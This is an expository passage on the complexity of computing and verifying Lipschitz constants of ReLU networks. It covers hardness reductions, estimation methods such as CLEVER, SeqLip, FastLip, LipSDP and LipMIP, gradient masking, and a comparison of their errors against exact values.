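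For networks of this kind, a lower bound on the constant is much easier to prove than an upper bound, which is what a guarantee of robustness requires. A single subset whose sum has length 5 proves that the constant is at least 5, and anyone can check it. Proving that the constant is at most 5 requires ruling out every longer sum, and no known method does this with a short proof for every network.

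### Verifying a network around one input

Verifying that a network is locally robust at a single input, meaning that it gives the same answer everywhere within a distance ε, is also NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for this result, and its own construction shows why one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard.

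The proof starts from a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains a k-coloured clique, which is a set of k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. The proof gives each vertex a whole number as its code, chosen so that no two pairs of codes have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13.

The network has one input per colour, and its score is a sum of two kinds of terms:

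- For each colour, a function of that colour's input is zero except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the codes of the vertices with that colour.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs is zero except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the sums that correspond to edges.

With three colours there are six terms. If the graph has a three-coloured clique, setting the inputs to the codes of its three vertices makes every term 1, and the score is 6. Otherwise, at every input at least one term is zero, so the score never exceeds 5. Each spike requires three ReLU neurons, so the network has three neurons for every vertex and edge.

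Let the network output "yes" when its score exceeds 5. All the relevant inputs lie in a box, the set of points within a certain maximum-norm distance of its centre. If the output at the centre is not "yes", which is quick to check, the network is locally robust there at that distance exactly when the graph has no three-coloured clique. With three colours, one can try all the triples, but the problem is NP-hard when the number of colours, k, can grow. Restricting the perturbations to a small size doesn't make the problem easier, because the box can be shrunk by any factor if the weights grow by the same factor.

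### Approximation

An approximate Lipschitz constant would often be good enough. An upper bound at most twice the true value would guarantee at least half the distance that the exact constant guarantees. But Jordan and Dimakis show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant even to within a factor of d^(1−c) on every network with d inputs, however small the positive constant c. Their theorem covers perturbations measured by the maximum norm or by the sum of the absolute changes.

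The proof reduces from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, where an independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The network has one input per vertex, which represents a label of +1 or −1. Each vertex also has a part of the network that is active only when its label is close to +1 and its neighbours' labels are close to −1. Each active part adds 1 to the size of the gradient. The vertices whose parts are active at the same input form an independent set, so the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest independent set.

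Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and turned out to be false in October 2026. But they need the hypothesis only for the difficulty of approximating the largest independent set, and P ≠ NP is enough for that. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest clique in a graph with n vertices within a factor of n^(1−c). The same is true of independent sets, because an independent set becomes a clique if we remove every edge from the graph and join every pair of vertices that had none. Since the reduction to networks takes polynomial time, the result for Lipschitz constants also follows from P ≠ NP, and Froese and colleagues cite it as an NP-hardness result.

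For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the Lipschitz constant to within any factor, however large, unless P = NP. (Froese and colleagues call these three-layer networks because they count the output layer.) The proof adds one neuron to the clique network. This neuron subtracts 5 from the network's score, so that the result can be positive only if the graph has a three-coloured clique, and then applies a ReLU. If there is no clique, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. If there is one, the constant is positive. An estimate that is correct to within some factor must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether the clique exists.

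This argument still holds if a fixed absolute error is allowed, because multiplying the output weight by a billion makes the positive constant a billion times larger and leaves the zero unchanged. The argument requires a second hidden layer, because a polynomial-time test can determine whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere.

### Networks with few inputs

The network in the maximum-cut reduction has an input for every edge of the graph, so the reduction doesn't show whether the problem is easy for networks with few inputs. When the number of inputs, d, is small, listing the linear pieces is feasible. With two inputs and no biases, each neuron switches on or off along one line through the origin, so n neurons create at most 2n pieces. With ten inputs and 100 neurons, there can be almost 4 trillion pieces. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, one piece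 for every subset of neurons that could be active.

Froese and colleagues describe how to list the linear pieces of a deeper network. The neurons of the first hidden layer divide the input space into at most about nᵈ regions, where n is the width and d is the input dimension. Within each region, the next layer's weighted sums are linear functions of the input, so that layer divides the region in the same way. With h hidden layers, this takes time n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest gradient norm across the regions, and verification can be done by solving a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) for each region.

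This running time is polynomial for any fixed d and h, but the exponent increases with d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is at most g(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the input, g can be any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, nᵈ is 10³⁰, while a fixed-parameter tractable running time of 2ᵈ·n² is about a billion. Testing whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output is fixed-parameter tractable, because it takes (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial.

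W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. The standard example is finding a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices. Trying every set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found an algorithm where the exponent of n does not depend on k. If any W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be too, including the clique problem. The conjecture that this does not happen is written FPT ≠ W[1].

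The network described above for finding a clique of k vertices has only k inputs, however large the graph is. An algorithm that verified such networks in time g(d)·Nᶜ would therefore also find these cliques in time whose exponent does not depend on k. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. This result answered a question posed at a conference in 2025.

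The same result holds for the Lipschitz constant. The proof adds an input that shifts all the others at once. If every term of the score is rising at the same point, the slopes add up in the direction of the new input. With three colours, the constant is at least 288 if the graph has a three-coloured clique and at most 280 if it doesn't.

Depth makes the problem harder. W[1] is the lowest level of a hierarchy of classes, and the problem is hard for level h when the network has h hidden layers. If depth is unlimited, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Li and colleagues explain how one input can be enough. A small network can compute the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times produces a zigzag with 2ⁿ pieces, one for each combination of n yes-or-no choices.

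The spikes in the clique network require negative output weights to bring the score back down. The first version of the work by Froese and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2026, therefore left open the case of subset-sum networks, whose output weights are all positive. In August 2026, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that this case is also W[1]-hard for Euclidean length, even if every output weight is 1 and every neuron has at most nine inputs.

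The proof represents a choice among m options by weight vectors that form half the edges of a polygon inscribed in a circle. Each option corresponds to its own pair of opposite corners. Measured from a suitable starting point, a sum of these vectors reaches the full radius only if it ends at a corner. The squared length of every other sum is smaller by a fraction of at least 1/(6(m² + 1)²). Additional inputs encode labels, and the total is longest only if the labels of different choices agree.

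Networks of this kind are convex functions, so finding the input with the lowest output is easy. Their Lipschitz constant is still hard to compute because it is the largest gradient norm.

### Cases that remain tractable

The longest sum in a subset-sum network can be approximated well when the network has few inputs. One method tries directions spread evenly over the sphere. For each direction, it adds up the weight vectors that point less than 90 degrees away, and it keeps the longest sum found. If one of the directions is close to that of the true longest sum, the result is nearly as long. In the example, the direction halfway between the two positive axes selects (3, 0) and (0, 4), whose sum has the maximum length of 5.

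The number of directions required grows like 1/ε raised to a multiple of d, where ε is the permitted relative error and d is the number of inputs. This is manageable for 5 inputs but infeasible for 784. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm can reach relative error ε in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for any fixed accuracy, but high accuracy takes more computation as d grows.

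Froese and colleagues give another approximation, which is randomised. It replaces the n weight vectors with roughly d·log d/ε² new ones that produce nearly the same set of sums, then lists the sums that could be the longest. This listing is the slowest step, and its running time no longer depends on the number of neurons.

For some norms, even the exact constant is feasible to compute. If the size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes, the constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. In a subset-sum network, one can find it by adding up each input's positive weights and negative weights separately and taking the largest total in absolute value. In the example, the totals are 3 and −3 for the first input and 4 and 0 for the second, so the constant is 4.

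Under the maximum norm, the constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. It can be found by trying each of the 2ᵈ ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to the d inputs, and adding up only the weight vectors whose entries, with those signs, have a positive sum. In the example, two plus signs give 3 + 4 = 7, the value found earlier. This method is fixed-parameter tractable in d, but images have too many inputs for it to be practical. Froese and colleagues extend both methods to convex networks of any depth by solving linear programs.

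### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that needs only 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) time, along with a computer-checked proof. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

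Several theorems about networks relied on the exponential time hypothesis. Froese and colleagues used it to show that listing the linear pieces is "essentially optimal", in the sense that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from a multiple of d to something that grows more slowly than d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana used it to prove a slightly weaker bound for subset-sum networks, with d/log d in place of d. Now that the hypothesis has failed, these claims are unsupported, but they may still be true. Lance Fortnow points out in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

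Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not affect the other theorems, because they rely on weaker assumptions. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that the hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Both of these statements could still be true if the hypothesis were false.

| Result | Assumption needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact constant with one hidden layer (Scaman and Virmaux) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
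| No polynomial-time verification around one input | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within a factor of d^(1−c) (Jordan and Dimakis) | P ≠ NP, through Zuckerman's theorem | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any factor with two hidden layers | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No algorithm in time g(d)·Nᶜ for verification or the exact constant (Froese and colleagues; Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
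| No approximation in time g(d) times a polynomial in size and 1/ε (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to d, or to d/log d | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |

If FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent must therefore still grow with the number of inputs, but perhaps only slowly. The results that still stand in the table do not rule out an algorithm that takes time N^(√d). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the lost bounds for other problems from the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites both *After ETH: the k × k Clique Hypothesis* and *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*.

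The new algorithm doesn't make any real network easier to verify. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it does nothing but exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables.

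### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern algorithms that must succeed on every network. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode graphs, with spikes at chosen places, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce anything similar. Trained networks could be easier to analyse, though the theorems don't show that they are. Jordan and Dimakis note that their exact method, LipMIP, relies on a kind of solver that usually runs much faster than its worst case, but they don't expect it to handle the largest image classifiers.

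A network whose Lipschitz constant is hard to compute is not necessarily sensitive. Dividing every hidden weight of a subset-sum network by 1,000 makes the network a thousand times less sensitive, but its Lipschitz constant remains exactly as hard to compute. Conversely, a network with one neuron and a weight of 1,000 is very sensitive, but its constant is easy to compute.

A loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant may also be enough to guarantee the answer at a particular input. At (0, −1), the three-neuron network has an output margin of 10, so an upper bound of 20, four times the true constant, is enough to prove that no perturbation of length less than 0.5 changes the answer there.

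## How sensitivity is estimated in practice

No fast method computes the exact Lipschitz constant of every network, so most methods bound or estimate it. Some give a lower bound, some an upper bound, and others an estimate that may be too high or too low. A few methods are exact but work only on small networks. Guaranteeing a robust radius requires an upper bound, because dividing the output margin by a number that is too low gives a radius that is too large.

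### Sampling and attacks

The simplest method computes the gradient at randomly chosen inputs and takes the size of the largest one. This gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network is that steep somewhere. For the three-neuron network, one sample with positive x2 is enough to find the true value of 5. But samples easily miss a steep stretch that fills little of the input space, such as the stretch with a slope of 1,000 in the earlier one-input example.

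It is hard to find the input where a ReLU network's gradient is largest. The gradient has the same size throughout each linear piece, so small steps within a piece don't show which direction increases it. Scaman and Virmaux tried other searches on trained networks with two inputs. For a ten-layer network, the largest gradient they found had size 17.1 using a fine grid of inputs, 10.0 using the data points, and 5.8 using simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point. Grids are practical only up to about five inputs.

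An attack also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because any two inputs do. The iterative fast gradient sign method changes each input coordinate by a small fixed step in the direction that favours the wrong answer, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Starting from (1, 1) in the three-neuron network, with steps of 0.1, it reaches a score of 9.8 after four steps and 10.5 after five, at (1.5, 1.5). The answer has changed by the fifth step, so the robust radius under the maximum norm is at most 0.5 (its true value is 3/7, or about 0.43). The score rose by 3.5 over a distance of 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant under that norm is at least 7, which happens to be its exact value.

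Which attack comes closer to the robust radius can depend on the norm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared the sign method with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by penalising its size. On a convolutional network for MNIST digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average Euclidean distance of 1.50, compared with 4.44 for the sign method. Under the maximum norm, the sign method found smaller perturbations, at 0.288 against 0.455. Using only one of the attacks would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness in one of the norms.

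### CLEVER

Sampling finds the largest gradient in the sample, and the true maximum is usually larger. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which the same paper introduced, tries to estimate how much larger. It works on one input at a time:

1. Take the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class.
2. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the input, compute the gradient of the gap at each, and record the largest size.
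3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted value serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the gap by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the number of samples grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit on its values. In statistical tests, it fitted the recorded maxima well for nearly all images.

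The score depends on the radius R, which the experiments set to 5. At the input (4, −1) of the three-neuron network, a ball of radius 5 includes much of the upper half of the plane, so every batch has a maximum of 5 and the score is only 0.4. With R = 1, the score is 0.67, which is the true robust radius.

A CLEVER score is meant to estimate a lower bound on the robust radius, so it should never exceed the size of a perturbation that has already changed the answer. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the target and perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the score exceeded that size for 25 per cent of images. The figure was 4 per cent for two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Some averages were also too high. On an MNIST network that used a capped version of ReLU, the average score for the least likely class was 3.31, while the Carlini–Wagner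 attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.35. A CLEVER score therefore does not guarantee that smaller perturbations will leave the answer unchanged, even on networks whose gradients are informative.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but a network's gradients are useless for finding them. The gradients may be zero or noisy, or point in the wrong direction. Attacks that follow gradients then fail, and the network appears robust. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that gradient masking can also make CLEVER overestimate a network's robustness.

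His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. The staircase rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255, which hardly changes the network's outputs. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost surely miss. With the staircase in front of the three-neuron network, the robust radius at (1, 1) is still about 0.6. But every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER returns its highest possible score, R, as it would for a constant function.

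CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, its slope is 5, and the three-neuron network's Lipschitz constant rises from 5 to 25. Narrower ramps increase the constant further and make the samples less likely to land on a ramp. If each ramp takes up one ten-billionth of a step, 512,000 random samples around a 784-pixel image have about a 96 per cent chance of missing every ramp.

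Goodfellow also pointed out that gradient masking can arise by accident. A sigmoid neuron's output levels off when its total input is very high or very low, and the slope there can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know which steps the network applies to its input. Since the staircase returns nearly the value it receives, designers can use a slope of 1 in place of the staircase's own gradient, and compute the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded input. At (1, 1), this gives a gradient of (3, 4) again, and a score of 0.6.

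Weng and colleagues tested whether masking gradients raises CLEVER scores, using a 121-layer ImageNet classifier and two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. When the target was the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 when colours were reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking did not raise the score. They added that CLEVER uses the scores before softmax, where saturation is less of a problem, and that random sampling tends to reach points outside small regions of masked gradients.

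This reply deals with masking that the designer knows about, but not with saturation hidden inside the network, and the substitute gradient is itself an approximation. Goodfellow's more general objection, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, also stands. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposed measuring how much masking a network has, so that researchers could detect it without designing a new attack for each defence.

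### SeqLip

SeqLip starts from the product bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux compute each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose and rescales the result. This turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For the hidden layer of the three-neuron network, starting from (1, 1), the first estimate is √17, or 4.12, and later ones approach the true value of √18, or 4.24. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping too early may give a product slightly too low to be a certified bound.

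The product is attained only if the output direction that one layer stretches most is also the input direction that the next layer stretches most. These directions usually differ, and the ReLU neurons in between can align them only partly by switching on or off. SeqLip takes this into account:

1. Write the Jacobian as a product of the weight matrices, with a list of zeros and ones between each pair to record which neurons are on.
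2. Allow every such list, even if no input produces it. This can only raise the maximum.
3. Split each inner weight matrix between its two neighbours, so that the product becomes a series of factors with one list in each.
4. Maximise each factor separately and multiply the results.

With one hidden layer, there is only one factor, and the method amounts to trying every subset of neurons. For the three-neuron network, it gives the exact value, 5, while the product bound is 4.24 × √3 = 7.35.

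Trying every list is feasible for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which is faster but only a heuristic, because it can stop too early, as the simple rule for choosing weight vectors did in the previous section. In their experiments, its results were within 1 per cent of the full search wherever they could run both.

In the best case, SeqLip reduces the product bound by a factor of about π for each hidden layer. The actual improvement was much smaller. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the product bound was 19,248 and SeqLip gave 2,463, compared with 17.1 from the grid search. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, SeqLip reduced the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million.

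### Propagating intervals

FastLip gives a certified upper bound on the network's sensitivity over a box of inputs. It first calculates the range of each neuron's total, layer by layer. The middle of the range is the total at the centre of the box. The range extends on each side by the sum of the absolute weights times the half-widths of the incoming ranges. A neuron is always on if its whole range is positive, always off if its whole range is negative, and undecided otherwise.

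The method then works backwards from the output to find a range for each gradient entry. A neuron that is always on contributes its full weight, one that is always off contributes nothing, and one that could be either contributes anything between the two. The bound is the largest gradient size these ranges allow.

For a box around (4, −1) that extends 0.9 in each direction, the first neuron's total lies between 9.3 and 14.7, the second's between −7.6 and −0.4, and the third's between −14.7 and −9.3. Only the first neuron is on, so the gradient is (3, 0) throughout the box and the bound is 3, which is the exact local constant. Over the whole plane, each neuron can be on or off. The first gradient entry then lies between −3 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4, so the bound is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is also exact.

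Intervals are less accurate when the same neuron affects several entries of the gradient. The network ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 + x2) has gradient (0, 2) when both neurons are on and (1, 1) or (−1, 1) when only one is on, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The first entry ranges from −1 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2, so the interval bound is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. This bound is too large because no input gives a gradient of (1, 2). The first entry is 1 only when the second neuron is off, and then the second entry is also 1. The product bound for this network is √2 × √2 = 2, which is exact.

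Which of the two bounds is smaller thus depends on the example. Since both are certified, one can compute both and keep the smaller. Jordan and Dimakis point out that FastLip belongs to a broader family of methods that enclose all of a layer's possible outputs in a simple shape. FastLip uses boxes, and other methods use shapes that fit more closely but take longer to compute.

### Semidefinite programming

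LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm without determining which neurons are active. It uses the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's weighted sum changes by p between two inputs, its output changes by an amount z between 0 and p, so z·(p − z) is never negative.

For a network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the method looks for a number ρ and a non-negative multiplier λ for each neuron such that

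ρ·‖d‖² ≥ (Σ z)² + 2·Σ λ·z·(p − z)

for every input change d and every list of numbers z. For changes that the network can actually produce, the last sum is zero or more. The squared change in the output, (Σ z)², is therefore at most ρ·‖d‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently if it isn't too large.

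For the three-neuron network, the best multipliers are 25/9, 25/16 and 25/9, which give ρ = 25 and the exact constant, 5. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, who use the method during training, note that it does not give the exact constant in general. The network that encodes the triangle graph in the previous section is an example. Its constant is √2, or 1.41, and LipSDP gives 1.5:

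| Method | Three-neuron network | ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 + x2) | Triangle network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Intervals over the whole input space | 5 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Product bound | 7.35 | 2 | 3 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A variant called LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons to get a smaller bound, but it wrongly assumes that the difference between two neurons behaves like a single neuron. This would mean that if two neurons' total inputs change by the same amount, their outputs must too, which is false when one neuron is on and the other is off.

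For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The inputs to the two ReLUs, x and x − 1, always change by the same amount, so the LipSDP variant gives a bound of 0. The version that Luo and colleagues state, with one multiplier per neuron, is valid.

### Exact values and verification

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, expresses the Lipschitz constant over a bounded region as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron gets a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If interval propagation has shown that the neuron's total t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two inequalities are enough to link t to a:

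l·(1 − a) ≤ t ≤ u·a

The inequalities require t to be between 0 and u when a is 1, and between l and 0 when a is 0. Further inequalities describe the gradient. Each neuron either passes on the slope from the layers above it or blocks it. For the three-neuron network, the gradient is (3·a1 − 3·a3, 4·a2), and the program maximises its size over all inputs in the region. The constraints must be linear, so LipMIP covers perturbations measured by the maximum norm or by the sum of absolute changes, but not by Euclidean length.

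If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. Its maximum is a certified upper bound because it covers every possible case and some impossible ones. Jordan and Dimakis call this relaxed version LipLP.

A solver can find the exact maximum by branch and bound. It solves the relaxed problem, picks a neuron whose variable came out as a fraction, and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one subproblem and off in the other. It can discard a subproblem whose relaxed maximum is below the largest gradient found so far. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. On small networks trained on artificial data, finding the exact maximum took 60 seconds on average, while finding a bound within 10 per cent of the maximum took 51 seconds.

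Verifying one input requires only the scores, so we can leave out the half of the program that describes the gradient. Suppose we want to prove that the three-neuron network answers "no" for every input within a maximum-norm distance of 1.5 of (0, −1). In this box, x1 ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 and x2 from −2.5 to 0.5. The three neurons can contribute at most 4.5, 2 and 4.5. These add up to 11, which exceeds the threshold of 10, so intervals alone don't prove that the answer is always "no".

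Branching on whether the first neuron is on or off shows that the score is at most 6.5 in both cases. If the neuron is on, x1 is not negative, so the third neuron contributes nothing. If it is off, only the other two neurons can contribute. One split is enough here, but k undecided neurons could require up to 2ᵏ cases. A verifier is fast only when most neurons are decided from the start or its bounds are tight enough to rule out whole groups of cases.

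### A comparison against exact values

Because LipMIP is exact, Jordan and Dimakis could use it to measure the errors of the other methods. They trained 20 networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each network, they computed the local Lipschitz constant in 20 boxes with a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. They also tested networks trained on artificial data with ten inputs, over the whole unit cube:

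| Method | Guarantee | Average error, 1s and 7s | Average time, 1s and 7s | Average error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | None | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network | None (invalid variant) | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
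| SeqLip, fast version | None | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product bound | Upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

On the digits, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as simple sampling and was only five percentage points closer to the true value. An estimate that is 37 per cent too low makes the guaranteed distance 59 per cent too long. CLEVER's estimates were too low on the digits but too high on the artificial data, so they can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

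Jordan and Dimakis listed LipSDP-Network as an upper bound. Its average was above the exact value on both tasks, but because of the flaw in its proof, it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The valid version allows fewer multipliers, so its bound would be the same or higher.

The comparison also puts the Euclidean methods at a disadvantage. The table uses the maximum norm, so sensitivity is measured by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound instead give upper bounds on the gradient's Euclidean length. With n inputs, the sum can be up to √n times the length, so Jordan and Dimakis multiplied these results by √784 = 28.

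The full factor of 28 is needed only if every pixel's gradient entry has the same magnitude. If the entries resembled independent Gaussian noise, the sum of their absolute values would be about 22 times the gradient's Euclidean length, and the conversion alone would inflate the result by 25 per cent. If a quarter of the pixels had entries of equal magnitude and the rest had zero entries, the sum would be 14 times the length, and the conversion would double the result. The error of LipSDP-Network, measured against the Euclidean constant, would be about +71 per cent in the Gaussian case and +7 per cent in the quarter-of-pixels case. It cannot be more than +114 per cent, because the Euclidean constant is at least 1/28 of the maximum-norm constant.

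The effect is larger in another of their experiments, which measured perturbations by the sum of absolute changes. Sensitivity in this case is the gradient's largest absolute entry, which never exceeds its Euclidean length, so no conversion is needed. Jordan and Dimakis say they applied the factor here too, and report an error of +16,147 per cent for LipSDP-Network. Dividing the bound by 28 reduces the error to about +480 per cent.

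LipSDP and SeqLip are also at a disadvantage because they bound the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, while FastLip and LipLP bound it only over the small box. On the artificial data, the conversion factor is only √10 (about 3.2), and the region is the whole cube, where many more neurons are likely to be undecided. These differences probably explain why LipSDP-Network came closer than the interval methods on that data.

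### Bounds that grow faster than sensitivity

The errors vary between networks, which matters when researchers use a bound to study how complexity affects sensitivity. In Scaman and Virmaux's networks with two inputs, going from four layers to ten increased the product bound from 33 to 19,248, a factor of 583, but increased the constant found by grid search only from 6.6 to 17.1, a factor of 2.6. Nearly all of the bound's growth came from it becoming looser. Jordan and Dimakis found that the gap between the fast estimates and the exact constant also widened during training.

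Exact values would avoid this problem, but they are available only for small networks. The digit networks in the comparison had 60 hidden neurons, and LipMIP took over a minute per box on average. CLEVER and the product bound can handle ImageNet classifiers, which take about 150,000 input values. Yin and Lesage-Landry cite several later versions of LipSDP designed for larger networks, but in their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still describe semidefinite and mixed-integer methods as requiring considerably more computation than the alternatives.

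### Which figure to report

The right figure depends on the claim it has to support:

| Claim | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| No perturbation up to a given size changes this answer | A verifier's proof, or the margin divided by a certified local upper bound in the same norm |
| This network is fragile | The smallest successful perturbation found, with its norm |
| The Lipschitz constant is about a certain size | The best lower bound and the best certified upper bound |
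| One network is more sensitive than another | Lower and upper bounds for both, from the same methods and over the same region |
| A classifier is robust on a test set | Robust accuracy and certified accuracy at the same perturbation limit |

The gap between the lower and upper bounds shows how much remains unknown. A comparison of two networks is conclusive only if the lower bound for one exceeds the upper bound for the other. After a check for masked gradients, CLEVER scores can help decide which networks to examine more closely, but they don't support any of the claims in the table by themselves.

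## Bounding sensitivity by weight norms and margins

The product bound was the loosest certified bound in the comparison with exact values, but it connects sensitivity to complexity more directly than the others. It depends only on the weights, whose size researchers also use to measure a network's complexity.

### Measures of complexity

The simplest measures of a network's complexity are its number of parameters, width and depth. Another is the number of linear pieces in its function. Two more depend on how large the weights are: the sum of squared weights, which many training methods penalise (weight decay), and the product of the layers' spectral norms. Dividing the output margin by this product gives a measure that also depends on the input.

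A network's size alone gives no upper bound on its sensitivity. The network ReLU(1000x) has one neuron and two linear pieces, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, and a larger weight would raise it further. Conversely, a network that computes a zigzag function with slopes of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many neurons and linear pieces it has. Size gives an upper bound only if the weights are also limited. If no weight in a layer with m inputs and n neurons exceeds w in absolute value, the layer's spectral norm is at most w·√(mn). For w = 0.1, this bound is 1 with ten inputs and ten neurons, and 100 with a thousand of each.

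A small sum of squared weights does limit sensitivity. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, an active neuron adds its input weights, multiplied by its output weight, to the gradient. The length of this contribution is the length of the input weight vector times the absolute value of the output weight, and the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most half the sum of all the squared weights. In the three-neuron network, the squared weights sum to 9 + 16 + 9 in the hidden layer and 3 in the output layer, for a total of 37, so the constant is at most 18.5.

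We can't conclude anything from a large sum, because networks that compute the same function can have different sums. If we multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number, its ReLU output grows by the same factor, and dividing its output weight by that number cancels the change. In the example, multiplying all the first-layer weights and biases by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 raises the sum from 37 to about 3,400 without changing any output.

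The product of spectral norms does not change in this case, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. It does change if we rescale only one neuron:

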